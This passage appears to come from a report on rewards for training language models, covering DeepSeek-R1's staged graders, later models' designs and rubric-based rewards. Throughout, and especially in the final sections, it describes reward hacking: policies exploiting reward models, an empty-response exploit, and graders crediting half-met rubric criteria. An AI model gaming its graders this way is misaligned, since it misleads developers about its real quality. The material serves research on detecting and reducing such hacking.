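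Having a holistic judge answer the problem first makes it close to a model verifier that supplies its own reference answer, so the method depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem. On programming tasks, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs and measured how far their acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate. Answering first reduced the excess from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

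The method also needs a final answer that the judge can match, which a condolence letter doesn't have. For open-ended writing, Zhou suggests that a judge might commit to a rubric before reading the response, but has not tested this.

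## DeepSeek-R1 and the practice of using reward models late and briefly

A developer who can't make a holistic judge hard to game can still limit how much of the training depends on it. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, and published unusually full details of the rewards used at each stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which learned from rule checks alone, and R1, whose training added neural reward models near the end.

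### Two rules and no reward model

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on example answers. The reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. The accuracy reward came from comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the correct one, or from running code against tests. The policy earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between specified tags. Because GRPO compares a response only with others in its group, the format reward has no effect once every response in the group has the tags.

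Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek gave two reasons for keeping neural reward models out of reasoning tasks. Its researchers had seen policies hack such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the models would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the training process. The burden of retraining matters because of the hacking. Wolf and colleagues found that repeated retraining reduces over-optimisation, so a developer who wants a long run against a reward model may have to train several reward models, whereas a rule check needs no such updating.

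Relying on rules limited what R1-Zero could practise. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because their correctness is hard to determine, and its science questions were all multiple choice, so a policy can earn reward by guessing. The rules also didn't cover readability, so R1-Zero could earn reward even though its reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

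### Reward models for the last 400 steps

For R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model and trained in four stages. It first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning to get Dev1, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems to get Dev2. Next, it sampled responses from Dev2, kept the correct ones, and added examples of general tasks such as writing and translation. It fine-tuned the base model again on these 800,000 examples to get Dev3, then used a second stage of reinforcement learning to produce R1.

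That last stage took 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used general prompts and rewards from preference models only in the final 400, although it had collected almost as many general prompts as reasoning problems. If these steps kept the earlier batch size of 32, they covered at most 12,800 general prompts, about a sixth of the 78,000 available. The policy would therefore have had little chance to train against the reward model on the same prompt twice.

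The paper gives the reward for the stage as a sum:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

The first two terms of the reward apply to different prompts, so a charming style can't make up for a wrong answer to a maths problem. Maths problems get the rule-based reward, while general requests get a format reward plus a score from either a helpfulness model or a safety model, depending on which dataset the request came from. The language reward applies to both and is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, it kept the language consistent but made the model's coding slightly worse.

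The helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses to questions that didn't require reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, labelled the pairs in place of people. It judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order so that position would not bias the result. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference in average score. The preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, which made the reward model less likely to learn to favour long answers. During R1's training, the reward model scored only the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning.

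DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. The model scored responses individually rather than in pairs, and it scored the reasoning as well as the answer because harmful content can appear in either.

Even with the prompts separated, a trivial preference of the reward model can influence the policy as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. If half of the responses to a request for a condolence letter score 1.21 and the other half 1.20, their advantages are +1 and −1. Right and wrong answers to a maths problem get the same advantages when the policy solves it half the time.

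### The run that showed hacking

DeepSeek kept the preference phase short because its researchers found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. The paper's supplement shows a run in which the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. The researchers attribute this to biases or errors in the helpfulness reward model.

The run is good evidence that training against the helpfulness model can damage reasoning, but weaker evidence that the policy was gaming that model. Codeforces doesn't measure helpfulness, so the policy might have become more helpful while getting worse at programming. Ruling this out would have required a separate measure of helpfulness, such as human ratings. The supplement doesn't include one, or describe the responses that earned the high rewards. Either way, the training damaged a skill that the helpfulness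 model was never meant to grade. Keeping the reward models away from maths and coding problems may not protect those skills, because the same weights produce every kind of response.

### What the final stage improved

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. The table of results includes Arena-Hard, which, like AlpacaEval 2, uses a judge model to compare answers to user requests.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
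|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The first round of reasoning training, from Dev1 to Dev2, raised the AIME score by 15 points, raised AlpacaEval 2 by less than 6 and lowered Arena-Hard by almost 4. The final stage raised AlpacaEval 2 by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7, but AIME by less than 2. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude in the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that reasoning training has little influence on benchmarks of user preference.

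The DeepSeek-R1 paper also describes the final stage's gains in code and maths as marginal. That fits the maths scores, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than in either of the two previous stages. The first 1,300 steps of the final stage, which used only reasoning problems, may explain much of that rise. The table has no scores from step 1,300, so we can't separate the effect of those steps from that of the last 400. Still, most of the jump in AlpacaEval 2 probably came from the general prompts and preference rewards, because earlier reasoning training had done little to raise that score.

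It is less clear how much of the jump users would notice, because the reward and the benchmarks were similar. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the preference pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, in which a judge writes its own answer, corrects any mistakes in the two responses, considers whether they are helpful, relevant and concise, and chooses one of five verdicts. Training therefore rewarded the policy for writing what a judge would prefer under much the same instructions as Arena-Hard's.

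A different judge, GPT-4 Turbo, scored both benchmarks. The final stage closed 67% of the remaining gap to a perfect score on AlpacaEval 2 and 68% on Arena-Hard, even though DeepSeek had not copied AlpacaEval 2's format. A narrow fit to one prompt would not produce such similar gains, but preferences common to many judge models could. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the two judges may have similar preferences.

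Two other results depend less on such preferences. The final stage raised the score on IFEval, which a program grades, by 5.2 points. On January 24, 2025, R1 tied for first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. People liked the finished model, but without a ranking for Dev3, it's unclear how much the final stage contributed to that. The final stage probably made R1 more useful for general requests, though the judged benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement.

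### Models that helped before the reward models arrived

R1's training relied on the judgment of other models well before the last 400 steps. About 600,000 of the examples used to train Dev3 were reasoning responses that had passed a correctness filter. Where rules couldn't check the answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared the response with a reference answer. The first round of reinforcement learning had used only rules to reward reasoning, so the filter allowed R1 to train on problems that this round had excluded.

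An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, also helped prepare rule checks by writing programs that generated test inputs for contest problems. DeepSeek discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, then selected tests that caught known wrong solutions. The model's mistakes can therefore be found and removed before training, and a program still does the grading.

A verifier is less dangerous as a filter than as a reward because the policy can't keep adapting to the verifier's errors. In the earlier calculation for Qwen2.5-72B, twenty rounds of reinforcement learning raised the share of responses using an empty exploit from 0.1% to about 71%. A single round of filtering with the same verifier would raise it only to about 0.15%. A filtered dataset also stays fixed, so developers can inspect it before training on it. DeepSeek removed responses with mixed languages or long paragraphs at this stage.

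### Which graders later models used

Moonshot AI combined both kinds of reward in one reinforcement learning framework for *Kimi K2* (2025). According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a reader's summary of the report, answers to maths, coding and logic problems received a pass or a fail. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, the model itself compared pairs of responses using rubrics, and training also refined this critic. The critic is a rubric grader, unlike R1's helpfulness model, which was a holistic judge.

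*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, follows R1's order more closely. Its first stage of reinforcement learning covers maths, science, code and reasoning with tools. Judge models or other evaluation systems, chosen by domain and problem source, give a reward of 1 or 0. The second stage trains the model as an agent on software, terminal and search tasks with verifiable results. The third stage covers general requests.

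In that third stage, Z.ai combines rules, neural reward models and generative judges. It describes neural reward models as efficient and consistent but easier to hack than generative judges, which it describes as more variable. This variability may be the lesser problem, since random errors do less harm in training than consistent ones. Z.ai reports no experiment to support these comparisons, so they are better read as its developers' experience than as measurements. It also uses answers written by human experts as examples of style, because it observed that training only on model-written text tends to make responses verbose and formulaic.

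After the general stage, Z.ai finished GLM-5's training with on-policy distillation, because it had found that training for one goal after another could weaken skills learned earlier. The model being trained, called the student, writes a response. Instead of using a grader's score, the update moves the student's probability for each token towards the probability that a "teacher" model gives it. For GLM-5, the teachers were the final versions of the model from earlier stages.

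DeepSeek has since moved further from the R1 design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models for different domains, each with its own examples, prompts and rewards. Rules or test cases grade the tasks that are easy to verify. For the others, DeepSeek uses prompts with rubrics and has the policy itself grade the responses, having abandoned neural reward models that output a single number. Reinforcement learning improves both the policy's answers and its judging, guided by a small set of human annotations.

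After this, DeepSeek distils more than ten specialists into a single student model. The training minimises a weighted sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the student and the specialists, measured on the student's own responses. Distillation entirely replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage used at this point in the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek still trains the specialists with an adapted version of V3.2's procedure.

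Moonshot appears to have made a similar change. *Kimi K3* (2026) lists general tasks among the targets of its reinforcement learning, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary, describes nine teacher models, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. General tasks therefore have their own teachers, instead of being introduced only after another model has finished training on code.

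The evidence for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, is less specific. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3 among the models whose reports suggest that developers used rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation. It adds that developers often document these practices only in part.

A developer can still avoid reward models altogether by choosing tasks whose answers a program can check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that used only such tasks, because the developers at the software company JetBrains didn't want noise from a reward model to dominate training. They ran this stage separately for two versions of the model, one that answers directly and one that reasons first.

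| Model | Grader for checkable tasks | Grader for open-ended tasks | When the open-ended grader is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Rules | Neural reward models | Last 400 steps of the final stage |
| Kimi K2 | Pass-or-fail checks | The policy, comparing responses with rubrics | In the same framework as the checks |
| GLM-5 | Judge models and other systems, 1 or 0 | Rules, neural reward models and generative judges | After reasoning and agent training, before distillation |
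| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules and tests | The policy, with rubrics | During specialist training, before distillation |
| Mellum 2 | Programs | None | Never |

Late use of reward models therefore continues in GLM-5, but it is no longer the general practice. R1 separated its graders by time, while DeepSeek-V4 separates them by using them to train different models. In all these designs, developers still prefer correctness checks where a task allows them. R1-Zero followed a stricter rule and used no model as a grader in reasoning training. That rule has weakened, since GLM-5 uses judge models from its first stage of reinforcement learning.

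It is harder to tell whether the open-ended phase is still short. DeepSeek gave the number of steps for R1, but the accounts of GLM-5's general stage and DeepSeek-V4's specialist training don't include one. All these models also have open weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their rewards, so they may train the leading closed models differently.

### Why late and brief use might help

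A short phase of training with a reward model can end before an exploit becomes common. If an exploit starts in 0.1% of responses and its odds against an honest answer grow by, say, 1% per step, it appears in about 5% of responses after 400 steps, 74% after 800 and nearly all of them after 1,700.

Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning gives a similar reason. Under the law, the true score peaks when d, which measures how far the policy has moved, reaches e^(α/β − 1), so a short phase can capture much of the improvement available from a flawed reward model.

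One reason to put the phase last is that later training can erode what earlier training taught, as Z.ai found. Thousands of steps on maths problems might therefore undo an agreeable style learned beforehand. A policy that has already learned to answer well also gets more reward from good answers, so an exploit gives it less of an advantage. And if the phase goes wrong, the developer can return to the version saved before it and repeat a few hundred steps instead of the whole training.

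DeepSeek's hacking run supports keeping the reward-model phase short, but it didn't test whether the same 400 steps would have done more harm at the start of training. The argument for using reward models late is plausible, but no experiment has tested it directly.

### What a short phase leaves unsolved

Stopping early leaves the reward model's errors in place, and no fixed number of steps is safe. An exploit that is common at the start, or that the grader greatly overrates, can dominate the model's responses in far fewer than 400 steps. The safe length also depends on the size of each update and the number of responses per step, so another developer can't simply copy DeepSeek's figure.

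Choosing when to stop also requires a measure that the reward model doesn't influence. A falling Codeforces score can show that a policy has gotten worse at programming, but not that it has become more flattering or started inventing comforting details in condolence letters. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update had a similar gap.

Training specialists separately solves part of the problem, because a coding specialist that never trains against a judge of writing can't lose coding skill by optimizing for that judge's scores. But a writing specialist can still learn to flatter, and it will then give flattering words a high probability. Distillation teaches the student to match those probabilities, so the final model can pick up the habit even though the last stage uses no judge.

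The main drawback of using a reward model only briefly is that the model being trained has less chance to improve. R1-Zero trained on checkable problems for 10,400 steps, while R1 had only 400 steps to learn from preferences about everything else. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that, for tasks without a reliable reward, they relied on supervised examples with human annotation and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. They describe longer training on such tasks as an open challenge and hope for a more robust reward model. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the company describes the scoring from its rubric-guided grader as "highly robust", but alongside that claim it reports no test of the grader over a long training run.

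## Rubric rewards: how a list of criteria becomes a score

Most conversations in WildClaims were neither maths nor coding, but DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last few hundred steps of R1's training. To train for longer on requests outside maths and coding, a developer needs a grader that can grade more kinds of request than a rule check and is harder to game than a holistic judge.

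In July 2025, OpenAI announced that its models had reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where each solution is a proof of several pages. Alexander Wei of OpenAI wrote in the announcement, which *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reproduces, that such proofs are hard to verify and that progress on them required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards.

Early in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he was very confident about progress on verifiable tasks. His remaining doubt was about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He said Anthropic already saw substantial generalization from verifiable tasks to others, but that it might prove incomplete.

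### How much skill carries over from maths to conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured this generalization by training the same small base model (4 billion parameters) several times, changing only the prompts and the grader. Each run used 5,000 prompts and the same algorithm. They then tested each trained model on maths problems (MATH500) and on two benchmarks of user requests.

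| Training prompts and grader | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, rule check | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, neural reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, neural reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Maths training with a rule check produced 45% of chat training's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% of its gain on Arena-Hard. General-Reasoner, which Ma and colleagues trained with a model verifier on 46 times as many checkable prompts from many subjects, did not close the gap, scoring 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. Chat training produced almost all of maths training's gain on MATH500.

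The model that judged both chat benchmarks may favour policies trained to score well on a reward model. But the gap on Arena-Hard remained when the scoring discounted length and formatting (77.0 against 62.8). The runs were also short, at 60 rounds of sampling, so they don't show whether the reward model would stay reliable in a longer one.

### Who writes the criteria

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026) traces rubrics to education, where they make a teacher's standards explicit. Some rubrics rate each quality on a scale, and others turn every criterion into a yes-or-no question.

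HealthBench, the best-known collection of expert criteria, tests how well models answer questions about health. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 conversations and drew on 262 physicians across 60 countries. Each conversation has its own rubric, and the physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. HealthBench was designed for evaluation, but its rubrics can also supply a training reward.

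Few fields have anything comparable, so developers usually have a model write the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a question and a reference answer and asked it to write 7 to 20 criteria. Each had to be self-contained, so that a grader without specialist knowledge could apply it. The model also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake).

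One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (a unit of dose) but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The resulting rubric has seven criteria. One essential criterion requires the calculation, and another requires recommending about 150. A less important one requires explaining why the first dose is only partial.

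The reference answer may supply only a small part of the rubric. For a question about the solubility of boric acid, the reference answer was a single sentence saying that the acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The model still wrote seven criteria, so most of them came from the question and the model's own knowledge. One criterion requires the response to explain the effect of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" copied from the question.

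Models tend to write superficial criteria when they rely only on their own knowledge. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such criteria typically assess coherence and clarity, and it proposes having a research agent search for relevant facts, constraints and common errors before writing the rubric. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for agents, found that model-written rubrics generally became stricter when people revised them, which suggests that models tend to write criteria that are too permissive or too vague.

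Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *QUBRIC* that open-ended requests lead to vague rubrics. When they simply asked a model to narrow the requests, it added invented references that no response could verify, so every response failed and the policy had nothing to learn from. They got usable rubrics by basing the rewritten requests on key points from a stronger model's answer.

### From verdicts to a reward

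Once the rubric exists, the grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula combines the marks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version that allows for both desirable features, which have positive weights, and faults, which have negative weights:

reward = (total weight of desirable features present + total size of the weights of faults avoided) ÷ total size of all weights

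In symbols, let w be a criterion's weight, and let g be 1 if the grader finds that the criterion describes the response and 0 if it doesn't:

R = [Σ w·g over positive weights + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative weights] ÷ Σ |w| over all weights

Suppose a user has started a new blood pressure medicine and asks why they feel dizzy when they stand up. The response tells them to get urgent help for fainting or chest pain and mentions dehydration as a possible cause.

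| Criterion | Weight | Strict verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to get urgent help for fainting or chest pain | 5 | Present | 5 |
| Names both dehydration and the new medicine as possible causes | 3 | Absent, because only one cause appears | 0 |
| Suggests standing up slowly | 2 | Absent | 0 |
| Tells the user to stop the medicine without asking a doctor | −4 | Absent, so the fault is avoided | 4 |

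The sizes of the weights add up to 14, so the reward is 9/14, or 0.64. A lenient grader that accepted one cause out of two would give 12/14, or 0.86. Some rubrics allow partial credit. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, has a judge mark each criterion from 0 to 4 and divides the mark by 4. On that scale, a mark of 2 for the second criterion would raise the reward to 10.5/14, or 0.75.

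The sum doesn't show which criteria a response met. A response that left out the advice on urgent help but met the other three criteria would also score 9/14, because 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. Training would reward the two responses equally, although most doctors would prefer the one that included the advice. A developer can give the essential criterion more weight, or count the others only if it is met. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the marks in a hierarchy that puts essential criteria ahead of additional ones.

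An empty response would earn 4/14, or 0.29, just for avoiding the fault. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses another common formula, which divides the points by the total positive weight. If faults count as deductions, the empty response then scores 0 and the response in the table scores 5/10.

With GRPO, this choice makes no difference by itself. Both formulas shift and rescale the same point total, and GRPO removes any shift or rescaling that all the responses to a prompt share. The choice matters if the developer adds the rubric score to another reward or replaces negative scores with zero.

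Negative weights also require careful wording. In the boric acid rubric, one criterion with a weight of −1 is that the answer "must not" make a certain mistake. An answer that avoids the mistake satisfies this criterion, so applying the formula literally would subtract a point. In training, Gunjal and colleagues prevented this by wording every pitfall as something the response does well, such as avoiding misinformation, and giving it a positive weight.

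A rule check is the simplest case of this formula, with a single criterion that a program can test. More criteria give the policy more to learn from. If no response to the question about dizziness is perfect, the policy learns nothing from an all-or-nothing check, but the rubric still separates a response that mentions urgent help from one that doesn't.

### The Rubrics as Rewards experiment

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether rubric rewards improve a policy. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, for 300 steps with 16 responses per prompt. They used about 20,000 prompts each from medicine and science. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini graded the responses.

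They compared two ways of combining the criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the marks, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version is partly a holistic judge, because without a formula, unlisted qualities such as length can affect the rating.

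The main baseline was direct Likert scoring, in which the judge rates each response from 1 to 10 without seeing any criteria. Implicit aggregation did best overall, with relative gains over direct scoring of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. A relative gain of 31% would raise a score of 20 to about 26. Explicit aggregation was easier to interpret, but the researchers found that fixed weights could be brittle.

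A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and free of factual errors, performed worse than criteria specific to each prompt because it left out what each question required. This is consistent with the criticism of superficial criteria in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*.

The gain on HealthBench may be inflated, because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and the test. A policy that had learned to exploit the grader's errors could have scored well on both. GPQA-Diamond has fixed correct answers, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the policy improved.

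The rubrics also have two advantages over direct scoring in this comparison, a list of criteria and information from a reference answer. A second experiment helps to separate them. The researchers trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No criteria or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
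| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Scoring with a reference answer alone raised performance from 23.9% to 31.7%, nearly two thirds of the total improvement to 35.9%. The weakest rubric method reached 32.0%, a gap too small to support Gunjal and colleagues' description of it as significantly better than scoring with a reference answer. Turning the reference answer into a rubric had a clearer benefit, adding 4.2 points.

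Physicians' and models' rubrics gave similar results, which suggests that a model with a good reference answer can do much of the rubric writing. Somebody still has to supply the reference answer, which limits how much expert work this saves. The test questions resembled the training questions, and the researchers acknowledge that this made the gains larger.

The number and range of criteria seem to have helped more than their exact weights. In a separate comparison, the score was 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% without the labels that marked each criterion's importance. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference, perhaps because the mistakes a policy will make are hard for a model to predict.

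### Why small judges benefit most

Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies with four different judges, with and without rubrics. The table shows the policies' scores.

| Judge | With rubrics | Direct scoring | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | 2.6 |
| Qwen, 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% | 0.8 |
| Qwen, 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% | 0.1 |
| Qwen, 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% | 4.7 |

The smallest judge gained the most, but the pattern is irregular. The 14-billion-parameter judge hardly benefited, and some of the differences may be noise.

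A test on fixed responses gave a clearer trend. For about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, the researchers took a clinician-approved answer and had another model produce a worse version. Rubrics helped judges of every size prefer the better answer, and helped the smaller judges most. The worse versions contained deliberate faults, so real responses may be harder to tell apart.

A likely reason is that a rubric reduces how much knowledge the judge needs. Giving the bicarbonate answer an overall score requires knowing that the full calculated dose would be dangerous, while applying the criterion only requires checking whether the response recommends about 150 milliequivalents in the first four hours. The model that wrote the rubric, or the expert behind the reference answer, has already supplied the medical knowledge. A large judge may have that knowledge anyway, so the rubric adds less.

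The same pattern appears in tasks where a model uses many software tools. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) has a model write a rubric from the task description and the available tools. The criteria cover whether the agent completes the task, chooses suitable tools, enters the right values and bases its claims on the tools' output. The paper reports that small judge models using these rubrics gave a stronger and more stable training signal than frontier models with generic rewards.

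### Rubrics for agents and larger models

The 2025 experiment used a small policy and single responses. Developers have since used rubrics to train much larger models, including *DeepSeek-V4*, whose largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters. Researchers have also extended the method in published experiments to agents, which may take dozens of steps to complete a task.

*DRACO* (2026) trains tool-using agents without a signal for whether they succeeded. A model writes criteria for each task after seeing the policy's attempts, and a judge identifies the steps that affected each criterion. Training then gives those steps a larger share of the credit or blame, while the total for the attempt stays the same. GRPO normally rewards every part of a response equally.

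The method raised task completion by 15.9 points on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks that agents carry out in simulated apps. It matched or exceeded a baseline trained with a success check on the same budget. This is strong evidence that rubrics can replace such a check, at least on similar tasks. But the researchers could show this only because AppWorld has a success check, which most tasks that need rubrics lack. When they removed components of the method one at a time, they found that assigning credit to individual steps was essential to the gain.

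Research reports are closer to the tasks that rules can't grade. *RubricEM* (2026) trains an agent to search for evidence and write long reports, using rubrics both to plan the work and to reward it. The agent averaged 55.5 on four benchmarks, the highest score among the open models compared. It came close to proprietary systems. The training also taught the agent to reuse lessons from earlier attempts, so rubrics account for only part of the result.

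### Between a rule and an overall score

A rubric grader covers more tasks than a rule check, and it answers narrower questions than a holistic judge. It is easier to decide whether a condolence letter names the loss plainly than whether it deserves a 7 or an 8. If the rubric grader gets one criterion wrong, a developer can find the mistake and see how much it changed the reward.

A rubric can also include rule checks. Yu and colleagues, who train models that read images, divide each rubric into criteria that a program can check and criteria that need a judge. For the first group, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. This prevents errors like that of Huang and colleagues' verifier, which treated a lone bracket as if it contained the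 reference answer.

To get this coverage, someone has to write the criteria and a model has to apply them. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which uses rubrics to select training examples for software agents, describes designing good rubrics as still largely manual. Hundreds of physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, whereas grading a maths problem requires only its answer. Criteria written by a model take less human work, but a mistake in them can affect the score of every response to the prompt.

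Marking each criterion separately also takes many more judge calls. The medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues had 7.5 criteria on average, so grading 16 responses to a prompt takes about 120 calls, compared with 16 for an overall score. One pass through all 20,000 medical prompts would take about 2.4 million calls. Implicit aggregation avoids most of these calls but doesn't produce the separate verdicts that make errors easier to trace.

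*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics also make training depend strongly on the grader's quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared several graders with the majority verdict of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each. Developers still use weaker graders partly because GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run.

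## How rubric rewards are gamed, and what reduces it

A policy can raise its rubric reward in two ways without writing better responses. It can get the grader to credit criteria that the response doesn't meet, or it can neglect something that matters to the user but is missing from the rubric. A more accurate grader would reduce false credit but wouldn't fix a missing criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues designed experiments to tell these problems apart.

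### Measuring false credit

The researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on either about 12,500 medical prompts or about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and one with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong grader. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the policy's responses to test prompts against the same rubrics. The panel's verdicts had no effect on training.

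Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

For example, if the grader newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 13 points' worth, the rate is 65%.

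| Subject | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The rise in the false-credit rate is better evidence of hacking than its level, because even a grader with random errors would give some false credit at every checkpoint. The weak grader's reward also kept climbing after the reward based on the panel's verdicts had levelled off. Chance errors would not cause that, although they could raise the false-credit rate by making up most of the new credits once the policy had run out of real improvements. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points in medicine, so the problem wasn't limited to a small policy.

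Counting only unanimous rejections makes the measure cautious, but the panel can still be wrong. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, its unanimous rejections matched the experts' verdicts fairly well, scoring about 80 out of 100. HealthBench, the benchmark with physicians' criteria, provides a further check, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. There, the score of the policy trained with the weak grader rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

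### Half-met criteria and other grading errors

Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to sort all 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36%, the grader gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. In 35%, it credited something the response left unstated. In the other 29%, it matched too loosely, for example by accepting a related idea or a mention of the right topic instead of a specific claim.

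In the earlier dizziness example, one criterion required the response to name both dehydration and the new medicine as possible causes. A lenient grader accepted dehydration alone, which raised the reward from 9/14 to 12/14. If the response had also named the medicine, that grader would still have given it 12/14, so the policy would get no extra reward for mentioning what may be the real cause.

The same criterion could also produce the other errors. A grader might count advice to "discuss your treatment with a doctor" as naming the medicine, or accept low blood sugar in place of dehydration.

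The grading instructions already required a response to meet every part of a criterion to get credit, so reminding the models to be strict isn't enough. The weak grader gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but the mix of causes was nearly the same. Splitting a compound criterion in two should prevent some of these errors, though it gives the grader more verdicts to get right.

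### Graders with a planted bias

The reliability of an exploitation rate depends on the panel used to measure it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by deliberately building a known flaw into the reward. In its testbed, CHERRL, one judge scores a response against the rubric, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds an irrelevant feature that the researchers chose. This lets the researchers see exactly how much of the reward comes from the flaw.

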